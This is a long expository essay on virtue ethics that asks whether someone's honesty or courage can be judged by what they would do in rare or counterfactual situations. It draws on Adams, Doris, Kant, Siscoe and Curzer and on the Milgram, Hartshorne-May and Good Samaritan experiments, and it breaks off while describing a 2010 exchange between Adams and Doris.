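# Judging Character by What an Agent Would Do in Rare or Counterfactual Situations

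## What it means to judge character by what someone would do

People call one another honest, brave or cruel partly because of what they have seen the person do, and partly because of what they think the person would do in situations that have not come up. Philosophers disagree about how much these situations should count, especially those the person will almost certainly never face. Suppose a doctor has told her patients the truth for thirty years, even when the news was bad and a comforting lie would have been easier, but she would falsely tell a patient his scan was clear if someone threatened to hurt her child unless she did. Philosophers could disagree about whether she is honest, even though nobody has ever made such a threat to her and very probably nobody will.

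A virtue is a lasting good quality of character, such as honesty or courage, and a vice is a lasting bad one, such as cruelty. In *A theory of virtue*, the philosopher Robert Adams (2010) gives a fuller definition of moral virtue as "persisting excellence in being for the good", meaning favouring good things in an excellent way, in attitude as well as in act. Because the excellence must persist, a habitual liar does not become virtuous by telling the truth once.

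Philosophers commonly take virtues to involve dispositions. A disposition is a standing tendency to act, feel or reason in a certain way if certain conditions arise. A person can have one even if those conditions never arise, just as a wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever knocks it over. For a virtue, the conditions are eliciting situations, which call for the behaviour typical of that virtue, as danger calls for courage. A remote scenario is an eliciting situation that a given person is very unlikely to face, or never will. In *Diagnosing true virtue?*, Oakley (2016) discusses remote scenarios in connection with medical practice, and attributes to Immanuel Kant the view that failure in an extreme one shows the person never had the virtue.

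The threat to the doctor's child is an eliciting situation for honesty because the patient needs the truth about his scan, and it is remote because hardly anyone receives such a threat. The example works only if lying to save the child is a real lapse in honesty, even if a forgivable one. A reader who thinks the lie is justified, and so not a lapse, can imagine a smaller threat instead, such as one to the doctor's savings.

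### Having the virtue and being warranted in saying so

An attribution of a virtue or vice is warranted when the evidence justifies it, so a warranted attribution can be false. Suppose a colleague has worked beside the doctor for twenty years and never caught her in a lie. The colleague is justified in judging her honest, even if she has been falsifying records on night shifts all along. A new patient who judges her honest because she has a kind face may be right, but has no justification for the judgement.

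In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris considers a man whose crippling shyness always keeps his friendliness from showing. Doris leaves it to metaphysicians to argue about whether such a man has the disposition to be friendly, and focuses on the evidence. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who keeps calling the man friendly despite his repeated failures to act that way.

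Good behaviour is also weak evidence of character when most people would behave the same way. If nearly everyone is sociable at a certain kind of party, a guest's sociability there reveals little about the guest. Doris calls a situation "diagnostic" only if it is unfavourable enough to a kind of behaviour that the person's disposition explains the behaviour better than the circumstances do. The doctor's thousands of routine truthful reports are therefore weaker evidence of honesty than the few hard conversations in which a lie was tempting. This also explains why remote scenarios are so prominent in the discussion. The heaviest pressures would be the most diagnostic, but observers have seldom or never seen the person under them.

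### Why a trait reaches beyond the record

When people call someone honest, they mean more than that she has not lied so far. They use descriptions of character to predict what someone will do. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, gives the example of Jim, whom nobody has seen on a sinking ship, but who will do his duty there if he is courageous. People also use these descriptions to explain behaviour and to judge what did not happen, as when someone says that a loyal friend would have taken her side at the meeting.

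*Character and Consistency* states this practice as a conditional. In its simplest form, if a person has a trait, that person will show the relevant behaviour in the situations that should elicit it. Doris weakens this claim, since an occasional failure should probably not rule out the trait. In his amended version, the person will show the behaviour with some probability *p* that is markedly above chance. He gives no general value for *p* and doubts that one exists. Courage and loyalty seem to require great reliability, whereas a compassionate person may pass up a fair number of chances to be compassionate. Vices may require much less consistency than virtues, since someone who falters only now and then may still count as a coward.

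Aristotle held that a virtue is firm and hard to change, that a good person will never do hateful acts, and that the brave are distinguished by standing firm in the most terrifying dangers, not merely in frightening ones. Doris calls such traits "robust", meaning that they produce the right behaviour across a wide variety of situations, including ones that make it difficult. Psychologists can investigate whether many people have robust traits, and three investigations have been the main evidence in the philosophical debate.

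### The experiments

In 1928 Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published the earliest of them, a large study of honest and deceptive behaviour in schoolchildren. They compared how the same children behaved in different situations. As Doris reports in *Character and Consistency*, the children behaved inconsistently even in quite similar situations, and Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not an "inner entity" but "a function of the situation". Seeing a child behave honestly once therefore gave a teacher little help in predicting the child's behaviour the next time. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) cite the finding as a forerunner of their own work, but they also direct readers to a 1963 paper by R. V. Burton that reopened the question of how general honesty is.

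Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are far better known. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven for what they thought was a memory study at Yale University. A rigged draw made each of them the "teacher". The "learner", an accountant working for Milgram, sat strapped to a chair in the next room. After each wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next switch on a shock generator with 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, apart from a real 45-volt sample that each teacher received at the start. The learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, then fell silent. If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter went through four scripted prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

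No teacher stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 went to 450. Many of them sweated, trembled and stuttered. Fourteen Yale psychology students who had read a full description of the set-up had predicted, on average, that 1.2 per cent of people would reach the end. Psychiatrists expected even fewer, about one person in a thousand, according to Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience*. In a survey from Milgram's 1974 book, which Doris describes, respondents put their own stopping point at around 150 volts on average, and none expected to go beyond 300.

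These forecasts are the part of the study most relevant to whether attributing a character trait to someone is warranted. The students and psychiatrists based them on their everyday experience of ordinary, decent people, mostly in situations where no experimenter was telling those people to hurt someone.

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, and the results varied widely. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled the 21 versions in which going to 450 volts counted as obedience. Of the 740 subjects, 43.6 per cent obeyed. The table gives some of the versions they compared.

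| Version | Subjects who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gave the shocks; the subject only read out the words | 37 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room, pounding on the wall (the 1963 experiment) | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room as the subject | 16 of 40 |
| Subject held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Two other "teachers" refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Learner was a friend or relative of the subject | 3 of 20 |
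| Subject chose the level of shock himself | 1 of 40 |

The bottom row suggests that most of these men were not cruel, but the upper rows suggest just as strongly that their kindness was not robust.

### What later work did to Milgram's result

The basic finding has held up reasonably well. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, repeated one version with 70 adults but stopped at 150 volts, when they first heard the learner protest. He chose that point because 79 per cent of Milgram's subjects who went past it had continued to the end. HealthDay's *Researcher finds most will inflict pain on others if prodded* reports that 70 per cent of Burger's subjects were willing to go on, against 82.5 per cent of Milgram's. If the 79 per cent figure held for Burger's subjects too, about 55 per cent of them would have reached 450 volts, though this is an extrapolation because none of them had the chance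 to go that far.

A more serious doubt is whether the subjects believed the shocks were real. A man who thinks nobody is being hurt is not in a situation that would elicit compassion, so his pressing the switch is poor evidence that he lacks it. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) revisited an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of the 23 versions, subjects who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who did not. An earlier study, summarised in PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), drew on recordings of 91 conversations held straight after the sessions. Most of the obedient subjects justified carrying on by saying they thought the learner was not really being harmed.

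In *True believers*, Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) reject disbelief in the shocks as a general explanation of Milgram's results. They make their case to a wider public in Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They point out that subjects overwhelmingly told Milgram they had believed in the shocks, and that obedient and disobedient subjects reported very similar levels of belief. They add that people who know a shock is fake have no reason to tremble. They also count 20 replications around the world, some closer to the original than others.

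Both sides rely on what subjects said afterwards, which is weak evidence. Subjects who went to 450 volts had reason to claim that they never believed the shocks were real, but subjects may also have been reluctant to tell a Yale scientist that the deception had failed. Their distress during the sessions is harder to explain if they thought the shocks were fake. Perry and colleagues' result probably does mean that the headline figure overstates how many people would knowingly go to the end. But it concerns average shock levels, and a lower average among the believers does not show that nearly all of them refused, which is what the forecasters had expected.

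Explanations of why people went on also differ. The Open University's *‘Please continue’* describes a popular one, that subjects identified with the experimenter and his scientific purpose instead of merely following orders. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, reports on an analysis of the recordings that found that apparently obedient subjects broke the study's procedure most of the time. If that is right, "obedience" may be the wrong name for what Milgram found, though the subjects' conduct looks no better.

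### The seminarians in a hurry

In December 1970, Darley and Batson ran an experiment without threats or orders. They sent students of Princeton Theological Seminary, one at a time, to another building to record a short talk. Some were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured stranger after two religious men pass him by. Others were to speak on careers for seminary graduates. An assistant told each student that he was late, on time, or a few minutes early. As part of the experiment, a man slumped in a doorway along the way coughed and groaned as each student passed.

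Of the 40 students in the analysis, 16 offered some help. Five of the eight with time to spare helped (63 per cent), as did ten of the twenty-two who were on time (45 per cent) and one of the ten who were running late (10 per cent). Questionnaires about the students' religious outlook did not predict who would stop. Fifty-three per cent of those assigned the Samaritan talk helped, against 29 per cent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Darley and Batson were more careful about this result than commentators who have enjoyed its irony, and a sample of 40 is too small to show that a gap of this size is only chance.

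Some of the hurried students seem not to have realized, as they passed the man, that he might need help. Others arrived visibly anxious, having apparently decided to keep going because the experimenter was relying on them. Darley and Batson suggest that conflict rather than callousness can explain their failure to stop. They found that personality did not predict who stopped, but that among the 16 who helped, religious outlook was related to how they helped. Students with more orthodox beliefs tended to press a fixed plan of assistance on the man, whatever he told them he needed.

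Milgram observed each subject in only one situation, and so did Darley and Batson. But Darley and Batson assigned students to conditions at random, so their results still support a conclusion about individuals. If 63 per cent of such students would stop with time to spare and only 10 per cent would stop when late, then at least 53 per cent would stop with time to spare but not when late. Someone who saw an unhurried student stop and inferred that he would also stop when late would be wrong more than four times in five. These figures are very rough, because the groups had only eight and ten students, but being late for an appointment is a common situation. If a trait can fail to show itself there, the doctor's thirty years of truthfulness may be a less secure basis for predictions than it looks.

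### Situationism and three replies

Situationism is the view that features of the situation explain much of what people do and broad character traits explain little. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, quoted by Adams, puts it most bluntly, writing that "there is no empirical support for the existence of character traits." Doris is more guarded. In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* he accepts that people differ and that someone may behave consistently in very similar situations. He calls the dispositions behind such regularities "local" traits. He denies that they add up to honesty or compassion in the broad sense, since a small change in circumstances can bring a different local trait into play, and one person may well have a mix of good and bad ones. He thinks people should stop calling one another honest or compassionate without qualification. On this view, the doctor might have the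 local trait of being honest with patients in ordinary practice, but asking whether she is honest without qualification would rest on a mistake about what people are like.

Adams lists three ways philosophers have responded. Some are prepared to give up lasting character traits as a main object of moral judgement. They can still assess each of the doctor's acts and her reasons for it.

Others, many of them followers of the ancient philosophers, answer that virtue is a rare ideal. If so, we should expect experiments on ordinary volunteers to find few virtuous people or none, and the theory is compatible with 26 out of 40 men pressing the last switch. This reply is consistent, but it has drawbacks. Doris points out that Aristotle meant his ethics to help people become good, and that much of the recent appeal of virtue ethics comes from its promise of a lifelike picture of human beings. The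 reply also undermines everyday judgments of character, because if hardly anyone is honest, the colleague who calls the doctor honest after twenty years is very likely mistaken.

The remaining reply, Adams's own, is that real moral virtues are not extremely rare and occur in a wide variety of actual lives. He tries to describe the virtues in a way that allows this to be true of people like the participants in these experiments. To do so, he has to drop the requirement that a virtue show itself in every situation that calls for it, and explain how much and what kind of failure is compatible with being an honest person.

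## The strict test: one failure in an extreme situation disproves the virtue

Under the strict test, which Adams drops, anyone who would fail in even one situation that calls for a virtue, however unlikely, does not have that virtue. Oakley attributes this test to Kant and reads him as concluding that true virtue may never have existed, because human beings are prone to such failures. Oakley finds the standard implausibly demanding. Kant did doubt whether true virtue exists, but not quite for the reasons Oakley attributes to him.

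### What Kant wrote

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant writes that a cool observer, especially one made shrewder by age, will sometimes doubt whether the world contains any true virtue. He adds that morality demands pure honesty in friendship from everyone, even if there has never been an honest friend. Both remarks fit the conclusion that Oakley reports.

Kant's argument for the doubt, however, is about motives. He grants that most of what people do conforms to duty, but worries that self-love lies behind it, as when a shopkeeper charges fair prices because it is good for business. Even someone who makes a great sacrifice and, after searching his conscience, finds no motive except duty may really have acted from a hidden selfish impulse. By this argument, the doctor's honesty would remain uncertain even if someone threatened her and she still told the patient the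 truth. Kant does not say here that giving in to such a threat would disprove her honesty.

A few pages later, in a footnote on why moral teaching has so little effect, Kant observes that an upright act done steadfastly under the greatest temptations, with no thought of reward, far outshines any act with even a slight ulterior motive. He adds that fairly young children feel the difference. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he imagines telling a young listener about an honest man whom powerful people press to join in slandering an innocent person. The man holds firm even when his own family, facing ruin, begs him to give in. The listener's approval grows into admiration and then veneration. Kant wants to explain in both passages what inspires people to be good, and he doesn't imply in either that someone who would give in has no virtue at all.

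The best textual support for Oakley's reading is in a later book, *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793). Kant quotes a member of the British Parliament who said in debate that every man has his price. Kant says that if this is true, and some degree of temptation could overthrow any virtue, then St Paul may have been right that nobody is righteous. Here a temptation that would overcome a person seems to count against their virtue even if nobody ever offers it. But Kant's claim is conditional, and he leaves his readers to decide whether the politician was right. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage that First Things' *Allegory of salvation* quotes, he describes a human being who would do every duty under the greatest temptation, but he presents this figure as an ideal of perfected humanity.

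Kant's definition of virtue also gives some support to the strict test. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797), he warns that a habit of acting well, unless it comes from firm principles, is not ready for all circumstances and may give way to a new temptation. The doctor's thirty years of truthfulness could be such a habit. But Louden (1986), in *Kant's Virtue Ethics*, points out that human virtue, for Kant, only approximates a perfectly good will. The virtuous person still feels inclinations that conflict with duty, and virtue is the strength to resist them. Strength ordinarily comes in degrees, which fits poorly with a test that people fail if they have one weak point. Oakley's reading is therefore defensible, but the later works support it better than the *Groundwork* does.

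### A claim about every situation

Under the strict test, a person has a virtue only if she would do what it requires in every situation that calls for it. A single situation in which she would fail therefore shows that she lacks the virtue, even if that situation is unlikely and never arises. A failure under a threat that one doctor in a million will ever receive counts exactly as much as a failure in an awkward conversation that comes up every week.

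The strict test requires the virtue to hold in every situation, which makes it stronger than other views that also look beyond actual behaviour. In *Restating the claims*, for example, the philosopher Philip Pettit holds that to give someone the benefit of your honesty, you must be ready to tell the truth across a range of counterfactual scenarios, and a range need not include every scenario.

A defender of the test also has to decide which situations count, and should exclude those that change a person before she acts. Months of torture might turn an honest woman into someone who will say anything, but that does not show she was dishonest before, just as heating a wine glass until it softens does not show that it was never fragile.

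The best argument for the test begins with two doctors who have both told their patients the truth for thirty years. One of them would lie about a scan if someone threatened her savings, and the other would not. Nobody has ever threatened either of them, so their records are the same. Suppose that someone does threaten the first doctor, and she lies. She already cared more about her savings than about her patient's need for the truth, but nothing had forced her to choose before. It seems more accurate to say that her honesty always depended on her savings being safe than that she was honest until the day of the threat.

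Kant's moral psychology suits this argument well. In *Religion* he holds that everyone is moved by both duty and self-love, and that a person's character is good or evil depending on which motive they subordinate to the other. In ordinary life the two motives often lead to the same act, as they do for the shopkeeper, so a situation in which they conflict sharply can show how someone ranks them when ordinary behaviour does not.

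But not every failure reflects a ranking. People also give way through panic or exhaustion, and do what they themselves think is wrong. According to a translator's note to the *Groundwork*, Kant distinguished fragility, the inability to hold to good principles one has adopted, from depravity, the tendency to put inclination ahead of duty. A strict theorist can reply that virtue includes the strength to act on one's principles, so the fragile person lacks it too. This reply is fair, but it leads to a milder verdict. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, Kant gives virtue the value +*a*, moral weakness the value 0, and vice the value −*a*. A doctor who would give in to a threat out of weakness would score zero, and we would need further evidence to say she has the vice of dishonesty.

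The argument also assumes that an honest person puts the truth above anything that might conflict with it. That is plausible when the conflict is with money, but much less so when it is with a child's life. A doctor who would lie only to save her child fails the strict test, and so does a doctor who would lie for a free lunch. This is odd, because the argument starts from what people rank above honesty, yet the result of the test doesn't depend on what that is.

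### Perfection as the meaning of the word

Another defence of the strict test is based on what virtue words mean. Siscoe (2020) argues in *The Demandingness of Virtue* that "honest" and "just" name the top of a scale, so they are strictly true only of people who are perfectly honest or just.

He draws on linguists' distinction between relative and absolute adjectives. "Long" is relative, because how long something must be to count as long depends on the context. Long hair on a baby would be short on an adult. "Straight" is absolute, because it always refers to the end of the scale, where there is no bend at all. One way to tell them apart is to ask someone to pick out an object. If one of two middling-length pipes is clearly longer, you can sensibly say "Point to the long one." But "Point to the straight one" is a strange request when both sticks in front of you are bent, even if one is less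 bent than the other.

Siscoe thinks "honest" behaves like "straight". Suppose Mark has told four white lies this week and Susan has told two. Susan is more honest than Mark, but it would be odd to ask someone to point to the honest person. If Susan had told none, the request would make sense. He applies the same reasoning to dispositions. Someone who is disposed to lie in only one scenario becomes honest by losing that disposition, as a stick with one degree of bend becomes straight by losing the bend. So a person with even one disposition to lie is not honest, even if the scenario will never arise. This argument leads to the strict test without any claim about what the person values.

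People call imperfect friends and parents honest. Siscoe compares this to calling a nine-inch stick ten inches long, which is false but often close enough. He is not confident that the view applies to every virtue. "Completely honest" is a natural phrase, but "completely courageous" and "completely generous" sound wrong, which suggests that courage and generosity may have no maximum degree.

The linguistic evidence is suggestive, but it depends on delicate judgements about what sounds odd. If Mark were a swindler and Susan told two white lies a week, most people could easily point to the honest one. Siscoe can call that loose talk, but the more often he has to do so, the less the tests prove. Even if he is right that "honest" is an absolute adjective, this may matter less than it seems. He says the same of "healthy". Perhaps nobody is perfectly healthy, but a doctor still has good reason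 to tell some patients that they are healthy and others that they are not.

### If nobody passes

Very few people, if any, would act well in every possible situation that calls for a virtue, and Milgram's results suggest that many would fail in situations far milder than those philosophers invent. In the conference paper *Against Idealization in Virtue Ethics*, Curzer (2015) objects that if only ideal virtue counts as virtue, then nobody is virtuous, which he thinks contradicts both our moral experience and the way we talk. His example, Algernon, handles money and anger less well than he should but deals well, though not perfectly, with physical danger and pleasure. Most people would call Algernon courageous and temperate, and Curzer sees no reason to correct them.

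The ancient Stoics accepted the conclusion that Curzer finds absurd. They taught that only the perfectly wise sage is virtuous, that sages hardly ever appear, and that everyone else is vicious. Siscoe (2020), in *Stoic Virtue*, quotes their comparison to a drowning man, who drowns as surely an arm's length below the surface as five hundred fathoms down. Kant's remark about the honest friend suggests a gentler way to accept the conclusion, which is that duty can require perfect honesty of people even if no one has ever achieved it. This is a good defence of perfect honesty as a standard to aim at, but someone deciding which doctor to trust can't use a standard that no doctor meets to choose between them.

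Curzer also argues that the strict view leaves no room for heroism. He defines heroic virtue as a disposition to do great things in favourable circumstances, and good things in circumstances so terrible that acting badly would be excusable. If ordinary virtue requires good conduct even in the most terrible circumstances, heroic virtue adds nothing in those circumstances. Kant's story supports Curzer because the young listener's response rises from approval to veneration as the pressure on the honest man increases. That would be puzzling if staying honest to the end were the minimum that honesty requires.

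Some support for the strict test comes from people who hid Jews during the Holocaust and said afterwards that they had done nothing unusual, only what anyone would or should have done. If they were right, what looks like heroism was ordinary goodness. In *Virtue and Heroism*, Annas (2016) takes such statements seriously and criticises theories that treat them as false modesty. But she also objects to theories on which only the people we call heroes get things right, because ordinary people could not live by them. Her objection is to theories of right action, but it also applies to the strict test, which is a view about character. Even if the rescuers were right about what everyone ought to do, it does not follow that a neighbour who was too frightened to hide anyone had no kindness.

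### Ranking people who all fail

The Stoic picture of drowning also raises the objection that if everyone below perfection is equally without virtue, nobody can be better than anybody else. *Stoic Virtue* quotes Annas, who says that the Stoic position allows no difference between mediocre people and horrendously vicious ones, and Lawrence Becker, who says that it makes serial killers and their innocent victims equally vicious.

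Siscoe replies that absolute adjectives still allow comparisons. A road can be straighter than a river even if neither is straight. Similarly, the doctor can be more honest than a swindler even if neither is strictly honest, and a person can become more honest without ever becoming strictly honest. Calling the doctor honest is then a loose but useful way of saying that she is close to strictly honest. This answers the complaint as Annas and Becker state it.

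Curzer would add that such comparisons do not require an ideal. People can tell that one chair is better than another without any idea of a perfect chair, and can judge a cook by comparing her with their own mother, who was not a perfect cook. He is probably right about chairs, but honesty may be different, since the top of its scale is easy to describe as the absence of any disposition to lie when one should not. Curzer also warns that ideals can make people give up, and that abusers use them to persuade their victims that they are failures. These are reasons to use ideals carefully, but they do not show that the strict test is false.

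A more serious problem with the reply is that the strict theorist needs a way to measure which of two imperfect people is closer to perfect honesty. Counting the situations in which each would lie will not work, because one can imagine endlessly many. A doctor who would lie under a thousand slightly different threats to her child should not rank below a colleague who lies every Friday about why he is leaving early. The strict theorist could give less weight to situations that hardly ever arise, or to failures under pressure that few people could withstand. But if those weights help compare people, it is hard to see why they should not also help decide whether the doctor is honest.

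Siscoe's account of loose talk leads to a similar difficulty. He says that how much imprecision is acceptable depends on the purpose, which is why a kitchen knife can be clean enough for cooking but too dirty for surgery. A patient who asks whether the doctor is honest wants to know whether she is honest enough to rely on. From the strict test, he learns only that she is not perfect. Curzer proposes building "good enough" into the definition of virtue, so that someone who acts wrongly only very rarely can still be virtuous. That requires specifying how rare the wrong acts must be, and whether one that will almost certainly never happen should count at all.

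## Adams's account: virtues as traits that hold with a probability

Adams does not give the number that Curzer's "good enough" requires. He writes that his theory "does not provide an algorithm for virtue", and he leaves judgements of excellence largely to moral perceptiveness. In Part Three of *A Theory of Virtue* (2006), he asks whether there really are any virtues. He wants an answer that fits the psychological evidence, partly because he cares about how people can foster good qualities in themselves and others, and a parent or teacher can do little to foster a quality that no child could have.

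### More than a pattern of behaviour

To be for something, in Adams's sense, is to be disposed to favour it in action, desire, emotion or feeling. A virtuous person may favour a person, a state of affairs or a beautiful object. The doctor is for her patients' knowing the truth if she tells it to them, wants them to understand it, and is troubled when a colleague misleads one of them. Favouring good things is not enough for virtue, because someone can do it for selfish reasons. A doctor who told the truth only to avoid lawsuits would do her patients good but would lack the excellence that Adams requires.

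Adams writes that virtues are "not simply patterns of action" (p. 161, quoted in Ethika Politika's *Virtue as ‘Being for the Good’*, 2014). He says they are, for the most part, tendencies to act in particular ways or from particular motives, outlooks or commitments, or the states behind such tendencies. If he is right, thirty years of truthful reports are evidence of the doctor's honesty but do not constitute it. A lapse is also only evidence, because she may not care about the truth, or she may care about it but something stopped her from acting on it.

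Doris agrees that there is more to character than behaviour. In *Character and Consistency* he mentions a Nazi whom nobody can bribe to spare Jews, and whose consistency in acting on his principles does not make him a better person. Doris also thinks that an honest person presumably values being forthright, whereas an introvert may not value being quiet at parties. But he still considers behaviour important. He remarks that "his ethical perceptions were always admirable, although his conduct was only average" would be an uninspiring epitaph. Adams has little reason to object, since acting is one way people favour things. He and Doris differ more over how far good conduct must extend to be worth calling a virtue.

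### Virtues made of narrower parts

In chapter 8, Adams argues that virtues are modular, meaning that they consist of narrower dispositions, each tied to a kind of situation. Physical courage and moral courage are two such modules, so someone may walk calmly into a burning building and still be afraid to contradict his boss.

Adams (2015) later gave fuller examples in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, which discusses a book by Annas. A soldier accepts great danger for a cause when he could try to run away, while a cancer patient has to deal well with pain and a danger of death that she can't run away from. People call both brave, but Adams sees no good reason to assume that someone who can do one can do the other. He adds that even among soldiers it seems fairly common to cope well with one type of physical danger and badly with another.

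He says much the same about honesty. A large study of children, evidently Hartshorne and May's, found little consistency in how honestly they behaved. He suggests this is because lying, stealing and cheating on a test are bad for quite different reasons, so a child may need different perceptions, motives and habits to avoid each. A boy who would never take a classmate's money may not have grasped what is wrong with copying her answers. This plausibly explains why children who don't steal may still cheat, but it is less help in explaining why the children were inconsistent in quite similar situations, where the same reasons for being honest would seem to apply.

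Modularity also limits how much a failure can disprove. Aristotle held that a person has one virtue of character only if she has them all. *Character and Consistency* explains that this view rests on the ideas that virtue reliably produces right conduct and that ethical considerations depend on one another. A soldier can't tell whether he should fight to the death unless he knows whether his cause is just, so courage without justice may lead him to do something stupid or brutal. If Aristotle were right, proof that the doctor was cruel to her brother would also prove that she was not honest with her patients. Adams rejects this view in chapters 10 and 11, arguing that people can have some virtues, and some degree of good character overall, without having every virtue.

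One worry is that it is too easy to posit modules. In *Should excellences be found everywhere?* (2008), a post on the blog of a class that was reading Adams's book, a student complains that tying virtues to situations multiplies them until nearly anything could be a virtue. Remote scenarios raise a related difficulty. Suppose someone threatens the doctor's savings and she lies about the scan. An admirer could say that honesty with patients and honesty under threat are separate modules, and that she still has the one he always praised her for. He could explain away any failure in the same way.

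Adams has a reasonable answer, because he wants a classification of traits that are "psychologically and causally actual". A module must then be something in the doctor's psychology that explains what she does on a range of occasions. Her admirer can't create one by setting apart a single embarrassing lie. But applying this answer requires knowing where one module actually ends and another begins. Nobody has seen the doctor threatened, so nobody knows whether the disposition behind her everyday truthfulness would also operate under threat.

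### Traits that sometimes give way

As Ethika Politika reports, Adams also replies to the situationists that traits may be probabilistic, making a kind of behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it. On a busy afternoon, an honest doctor might tell a patient that she has read his file when she has only glanced at it, although on most such afternoons she would admit it. In chapter 9, Adams adds that virtues are frail, meaning that a situation can overpower them. A doctor whose honesty is frail might lie every time someone threatened her savings and tell the truth otherwise.

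Someone who has seen the doctor lie once can't tell which of these failures explains it, but each supports a different prediction. If the lie about the file was a chance lapse, she will probably tell the truth the next time she is in the same position. If pressure overcame her, she will probably lie again under the same pressure and stop when it is removed. If she lacks a module, such as honesty towards insurance companies, she will lie on their forms even without pressure.

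Milgram's main result is ambiguous in the same way. When 26 of 40 men went to 450 volts, each man may have had roughly a 65 per cent chance of obeying on any given day, or 26 of them may have been men who would always obey and 14 men who never would. Milgram tested each man only once, so his figures fit either explanation. His variations give some support to frailty, since hardly anyone gave the maximum shock when subjects chose the level themselves.

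According to Ethika Politika's summary of his reply, Adams accepts that virtuous dispositions sometimes can't withstand adverse circumstances, as Milgram's experiments seem to indicate. He denies that this refutes the existence of virtue. Frailty of will and intellect can compromise people's moral character without controlling it, and people often choose badly outside the narrow range of situations they are used to. The summary also cites people such as Oskar Schindler, who protected Jews during the Holocaust, as proof that some do hold out. They do, but their example doesn't show that the men who kept pressing the switches in Milgram's experiments had any virtue. To credit any of those men with one, Adams has to show that a trait can give way as theirs did and still be excellent.

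Adams expects everyone to have weak points. One of the students quotes page 173, where he writes that "there is no such thing as complete human virtue", because any human life could be morally better in some way. The student paraphrases him as saying that morally excellent people are well prepared for familiar situations, but not necessarily for unfamiliar ones.

Unfamiliar situations are not the same as unlikely ones. A pilot who practises engine failures in a simulator is prepared for an emergency that will probably never happen to her, while a young man starting his first job is certain to meet situations he has never been in. If unfamiliarity is what matters, the doctor can be honest despite what she would do under threat, because nothing in her life has prepared her for threats. The low probability of her being threatened matters only because it helps explain why she is unprepared. Someone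 could accept Adams's point about preparation without accepting that a failure counts for little simply because it is unlikely.

### Whether a frail trait can be excellent

Adams holds that virtues are excellent even though they are modular and frail. By excellence he means goodness worth admiring for its own sake and not merely for its usefulness, and he argues at length against defining virtue by its benefits. This makes his position easier to defend, because a patient can admire how much the doctor cares about the truth while knowing that a bad enough threat would make her lie. If her honesty were valuable only for its results, every situation in which she would lie would make it less valuable.

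The student who complained that virtues multiply also objects that they can't be excellent if they are as common as Adams thinks. The objection treats excellence as being better than other people. Adams says that an excellence "should be appreciated for what it is, not for what something else isn't". He makes the remark while arguing against the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who holds that virtuous people love good things in proportion to how good they are, but it also works as a reply to the student. Good eyesight is no worse for being common, and a timid person's kindness still has value even if someone else is braver.

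A person with a frail virtue may still seem merely lucky. If the doctor would lie under threat, her clean record depends partly on nobody having threatened her. Adams gives luck a large place in his account of virtue. According to the blog, he argues on pages 159 and 160 that very virtuous people became so with the help of good examples, which not everyone has. He regards virtue as a gift, whatever its source, and denies that the effort it takes makes it less of one. He says a Mozart concerto would be no less beautiful if Mozart had struggled to write it.

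The comparison works well for how people come to be virtuous but less well for frailty, because a concerto doesn't stop being beautiful when the audience turns hostile. Fine glass is a closer match, since it can be lovely and break easily. But there has to be some limit to how frail a virtue can be. People value honesty partly because they can rely on it, and a trait that collapsed at the first temptation would hardly count as honesty.

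Adams offers no general principle that would fix this limit. In a review of Adams's book, Ben Bradley finds the treatment of psychology convincing but complains that Adams gives more a list of excellences than a theory of excellence. Adams replies to this kind of criticism that different traits may be excellent for quite different reasons, and that giving those reasons is already an explanation. That seems right but incomplete. Suppose two people disagree about a man who would stop the shocks at 300 volts and no sooner. One finds his compassion weak but admirable, and the other thinks he has none worth mentioning. Adams can ask them to look more closely at the man's motives and feelings, but if they still disagree, he has no rule to settle it.

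### Why Doris accepts narrow traits and doubts broad ones

Doris defines a trait as something that makes the relevant behaviour markedly more likely than chance, which sounds close to Adams's definition. Narrow traits can meet this standard, and in principle so can broad ones. Doris has doubts about broad traits because of what else he thinks people assume when they talk about character.

Doris calls the usual assumptions globalism, and *Character and Consistency* divides it into three claims. Consistency means that traits are robust. Stability means that a trait reliably shows itself when similar situations recur. Evaluative integration means that someone with one good trait is more likely to have others. Doris accepts stability, or something close to it, and his local traits require nothing more. The doctor's record is very good evidence that she is honest with patients in ordinary practice.

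Doris thinks the evidence counts against the other two claims, consistency and integration. In his view, systematic observation justifies expecting much less consistency in important traits than people ordinarily expect. He also doubts that the virtues go together, since an upright public servant may be an unfaithful husband. Some philosophers reply that they go together only within one area of life, such as work or marriage, but Doris believes that conflicting traits often appear even there. Adams thinks that people can have some virtues without the rest, so he doesn't need to defend the strongest forms of integration.

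Romero (2025) calls this gap between what people expect and what psychologists find the "disproportion thesis", and considers it Doris's best argument. He adds, fairly, that Doris needs to state the prior expectations as explicit quantities. Milgram could compare his result with the Yale students' forecast of how many people would go to 450 volts. "Markedly above chance" gives no figure, so a defender of broad traits can always say that she never expected honesty to be more consistent than it has turned out to be.

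### The exchange of 2010

Adams and Doris discussed the book at a session with Annas and the philosopher Rachana Kamtekar, and the journal *Philosophical Studies* published papers from the session in 2010. Doris titled his paper "Heated agreement" and presents himself in it as a peacemaker. He had reason to, since Adams had accepted much of what the situationists say about how people behave, and Adams's modules look much like Doris's local traits.

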